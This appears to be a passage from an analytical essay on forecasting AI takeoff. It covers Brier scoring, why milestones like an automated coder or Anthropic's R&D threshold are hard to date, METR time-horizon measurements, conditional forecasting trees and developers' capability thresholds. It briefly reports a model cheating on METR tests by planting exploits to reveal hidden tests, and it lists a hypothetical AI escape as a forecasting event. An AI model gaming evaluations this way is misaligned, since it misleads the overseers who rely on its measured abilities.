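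The point is largely correct for the grades up to the summer of 2026, though "nothing" is too strong. Suppose someone who believes in a fast takeoff would have given those early results a 70% chance, and someone who expects slow, ordinary progress would have given them 60%. A reader who started at even odds should then put the fast takeoff at about 54% after seeing the results. The essay originally said that the two views don't diverge until very powerful AI exists. When Lifland objected that some evidence should appear sooner, the author changed this to say that they don't diverge much before then.

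METR's measurement is the kind of evidence Lifland had in mind, because the second story depends on AI causing a speed-up. If the measurement holds up, it should change a reader's view much more than a year of good benchmark predictions would.

### What lateness costs

Stretching is a way of making a new forecast. It can't improve the score of the old one, and forecasters who publish probabilities have already agreed to a price for being late. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose a sceptic had given 20%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

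| | Halstead (60%) | Sceptic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coder arrives by January 2030 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| It doesn't | 0.36 | 0.04 |

If the coder arrives in 2032, Halstead loses to the sceptic on this question, even if every later phase goes as he expected. He could still beat her on the gaps between phases. Someone who had given 95% would score 0.90 and deserve to lose by much more than Halstead.

The same rule applies to forecasts that turn out too slow. A forecaster who gave a 4% chance to something that then happened scores 0.92, even if an earlier story of hers had the right year in its title.

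## How can one tell that a phase has begun?

A forecaster can predict that superintelligence will come about a year after the superhuman coder without knowing when the coder will arrive, but somebody has to recognize its arrival, and that is hard. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the dispute that followed. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, but only 62.7% without special supporting software. The foundation that runs the test said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Because people disagree about what AGI means, a forecast of what will happen within a year of it has no agreed starting date.

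### Could the company dismiss its coders?

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder much more strictly. The company must be able to run thirty copies per researcher on 5% of its computing power, with each copy working thirty times as fast as the company's best programmers. They measure speed by how quickly the system finishes tasks, not by how fast it writes or thinks. The system must also match top coders in different specialities. Checking all this would require the company's staff list and computing budget, and a trial against its best programmers.

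The automated coder is a less demanding milestone, with no thirtyfold requirements. According to the AI Futures Project, such a system, if deployed today, would be as productive on its own as human coders working without AI. A company at this milestone would lose as much by switching off its coding AI as by dismissing all its human coders.

No company has to choose between its AI and its coders, so outsiders can't observe which it would keep. Suppose that a company's AI alone gets as much done as its 500 coders alone, and that together they get three times as much done as either would alone. The company has reached the milestone but still has good reason to keep all 500. Another company might dismiss 200 coders because it has run out of money. Layoffs and job advertisements are therefore weak evidence of whether a company has reached the milestone. Even its managers may not know, because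 nobody has tried running the company without coders.

OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a progress report from November. If output is proportional to staff, 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. At the automated coder milestone, the answer for a team of coders would be 100%. The answers are guesses, and many of the respondents do more than write code, but a rise in the median over several years would be informative.

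### Working backwards from a loose claim

In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt turned this forecast into something people could check before the deadline.

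He began with what such a system should be able to automate: all or virtually all of the work of AI research, the remote scientific work of almost any single company, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. Anthropic's wording varied between "we expect" and "could", so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%.

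Greenblatt then worked backwards from March 2027, using the sequence of events in *AI 2027*. In October 2025 he judged that reality was about four months behind the story, roughly at its June 2025. By his reading, the story reaches powerful AI in September 2027, 27 months after that point. Anthropic's forecast left 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027, so the same events had to fit into about 60% of the time.

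| Date | What AI can do at a leading company | How much faster engineers work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The starting point | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering | |
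| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research | |
| March 2027 | Meets the definition of powerful AI | |

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the table placed it in March 2026. He also said in advance how he would change his forecast if AI moved faster than he expected. If it had reached the June step on time, he would have put the chance of full automation of AI research before May 2027 at about 20%, and moved his median for it to around mid-2029.

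The weakness is that Greenblatt, rather than Anthropic, wrote the steps. If the steps fail, Anthropic can say it expected a different route. Greenblatt would have preferred the company to publish its own steps.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this didn't come true, and that the share of code written by AI was a poor thing to measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them only 20–40% faster, at a time when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed. An indicator that is easy to count can therefore be close to its maximum long before the phase it is supposed to mark begins.

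### The indicators in late 2026

| Indicator | Latest reading | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks with checkable answers | About a work week (November) | METR |
| Open-ended tasks that need judgment | Below human level (November) | METR |
| OpenAI's 4–8 hour research tasks completed by agents alone | 35% (October) | OpenAI |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached, OpenAI says (September) | OpenAI |
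| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% (August) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pace of AI progress compared with its past | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 (October) | METR, using Anthropic's data |

For much of the year, METR's time horizons were too uncertain to show whether anything had changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could hardly show the limit of its ability. In May, METR warned on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as putting exploits in its submissions to reveal hidden tests (METR, 2026).

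In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less stop measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. METR instead released a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than any in the old set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, when measured on the new set, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

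The new tests also bear on the next phase, the automation of research taste. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Opus 5 had earlier succeeded at choosing between research options, but on tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters judging whether AI has acquired research taste should give more weight to the open-ended tests, because real research rarely has known answers to check against.

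Inside OpenAI, agents manage much shorter tasks than METR's headline figure suggests. In October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore probably about three hours or a little less, which is less than a tenth of a work week. Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks would be about half of METR's, which would have given 20 hours.

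In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that forecasters can't assume a horizon from METR's chart applies inside a company. The growth rate at OpenAI is harder to interpret. OpenAI warns, according to a Russian summary of its report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates the models' progress.

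The success rate also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ones.

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own judgment, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. A month later, its agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours when they worked alone. Both can be true because the intern can have help, but OpenAI's definition sets no limit on that help and no required success rate.

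Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The index includes work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. When METR visited in the autumn, staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing entirely on its own, so "leads" can't mean that Claude does a quarter of the research by itself. The trend may still be real if the ratings have stayed consistent.

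Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work don't settle much. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and wording, among other things.

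In October, AI at OpenAI had not reached the task length Greenblatt forecast for March, but AI at Anthropic was speeding up research more than he had forecast. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Differences between the companies could explain some of this discrepancy. Assistants that fail at most long tasks may also still be very useful to researchers who know when to step in. If so, the research speed-up that drives takeoff can arrive well before AI passes any test of working alone, and a forecaster who waits for such a test will date the start of the phase too late.

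### A threshold with several dates

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. This is a lower bar than an automated coder, but it is the closest thing to an officially declared start of takeoff. Over four months in 2026, several possible dates emerged for when the threshold was crossed.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already reached the threshold. On 2 November, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November,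 it said that this model probably hadn't met it. A day later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how both November statements can be true. The documentation concerned one model, while the determination rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, either an observed or an anticipated doubling can trigger extra measures under the policy. That makes sense for safety, because precautions are most useful before the danger arrives, but it is awkward for forecasters, who need to know when the acceleration happened rather than when a company decided to prepare for it.

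There are 118 days between 15 July and 10 November. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast gave a median of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher. If the coder's arrival is as hard to date as this threshold, nobody will be able to tell whether that median was right, although they could still distinguish a gap of four months from one of four years.

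### Questions that wait for an event

Forecasters who can't date a milestone in advance can still ask what will happen within a set time after it arrives. For example, if a named panel agrees that an automated coder exists, what is the chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist within a year of that decision? Choosing which events to ask about is difficult, because there are thousands of candidates and most would hardly change anyone's mind.

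The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this, called conditional trees, and has tried it on existential risk from AI. Experts start from a distant outcome and suggest nearer events that might change their forecast of it. They estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the distant outcome would be if the event did or didn't happen. Each possibility forms a branch, from which they can ask about later events in the same way.

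The most informative question is the one whose answer is expected to change the forecast most. Here is an invented example for a forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2035 a 30% chance:

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches 95% on a popular coding test | 90% | 32% | 12% | 3.6 points |
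| An AI escapes and survives for a month | 2% | 80% | 29% | 2 points |
| A panel confirms an automated coder | 40% | 60% | 10% | 24 points |

For the automated coder, the average is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 points. Neither an escape nor the coding test is a good use of a panel's time if the aim is to learn about superintelligence. An escape would change the forecaster's mind far more, but it almost certainly won't happen, and she already expects the coding test to reach 95%, as it almost certainly will. An escape would still be worth watching for, for other reasons.

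The institute also looks for questions that could reduce a disagreement. If a sceptic thinks that an automated coder would raise the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 5% to 8%, its arrival won't bring her much closer to the view of the forecaster in the table. The two might learn more from asking how fast research goes during the coder's first six months.

If its condition fails, a conditional question is void and no forecast is scored. A forecaster can therefore make a wild claim about what would follow an unlikely event with little risk to her record. One remedy is to ask for forecasts both with and without the event, as in the trees, because one of the two will always be scored. The condition also needs careful wording. A question that began when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold would have started on 10 November, but one that required a released model to have met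 it would still not have started.

Even a well-worded pair of answers doesn't show what causes what. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be advancing fast or slowly, and that companies pause training in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Without a pause, superintelligence arrives by 2035 in 80% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones. A pause lowers each of those figures by ten points. Then

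P(superintelligence given a pause) = (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.35 ≈ 61%

P(superintelligence given no pause) = (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) / 0.65 ≈ 38%

Pauses make superintelligence less likely in every case, yet it is much more likely after a pause than without one, because companies mostly pause when AI is advancing fast. An official who wants to know whether a policy would help needs to know what would happen if somebody imposed it regardless of the pace of AI. An ordinary conditional forecast only gives the probability of an outcome once we learn that the policy is in place.

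### Thresholds that trigger action

A developer can also tie its precautions to an event instead of a date by promising what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a capability threshold doesn't depend on anyone's timeline, so the precautions start when the ability arrives, whether that is in 2027 or 2035.

OpenAI's handling of hacking ability shows the idea working reasonably well. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in this area for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached "Critical", its top level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Its September post *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.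 OpenAI didn't have to predict seven months earlier when a model would reach "Critical", and it began to act while it was still unsure whether Astra had.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay Amodei published on 30 November, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A forecaster can add such a wait to a phase without knowing when the phase will begin. If a takeoff involved four new models, 14-day waits would add at most eight weeks, and 60-to-90-day waits would add at most eight to twelve months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research.

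These rules help a forecaster only if the developer keeps them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change before any model had met the condition for a pause. Anyone who had included the pause in a forecast of takeoff would have had to remove it, even though the technology had not changed.

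A company may also slow down without having promised to. Amodei disclosed in a November essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. A written threshold is therefore only moderate evidence of what a developer will do. It is better evidence when someone outside the company decides whether a model has reached it, but no outsider decided OpenAI's "Critical" designation or Anthropic's determination. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September but wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold (METR, 2026).
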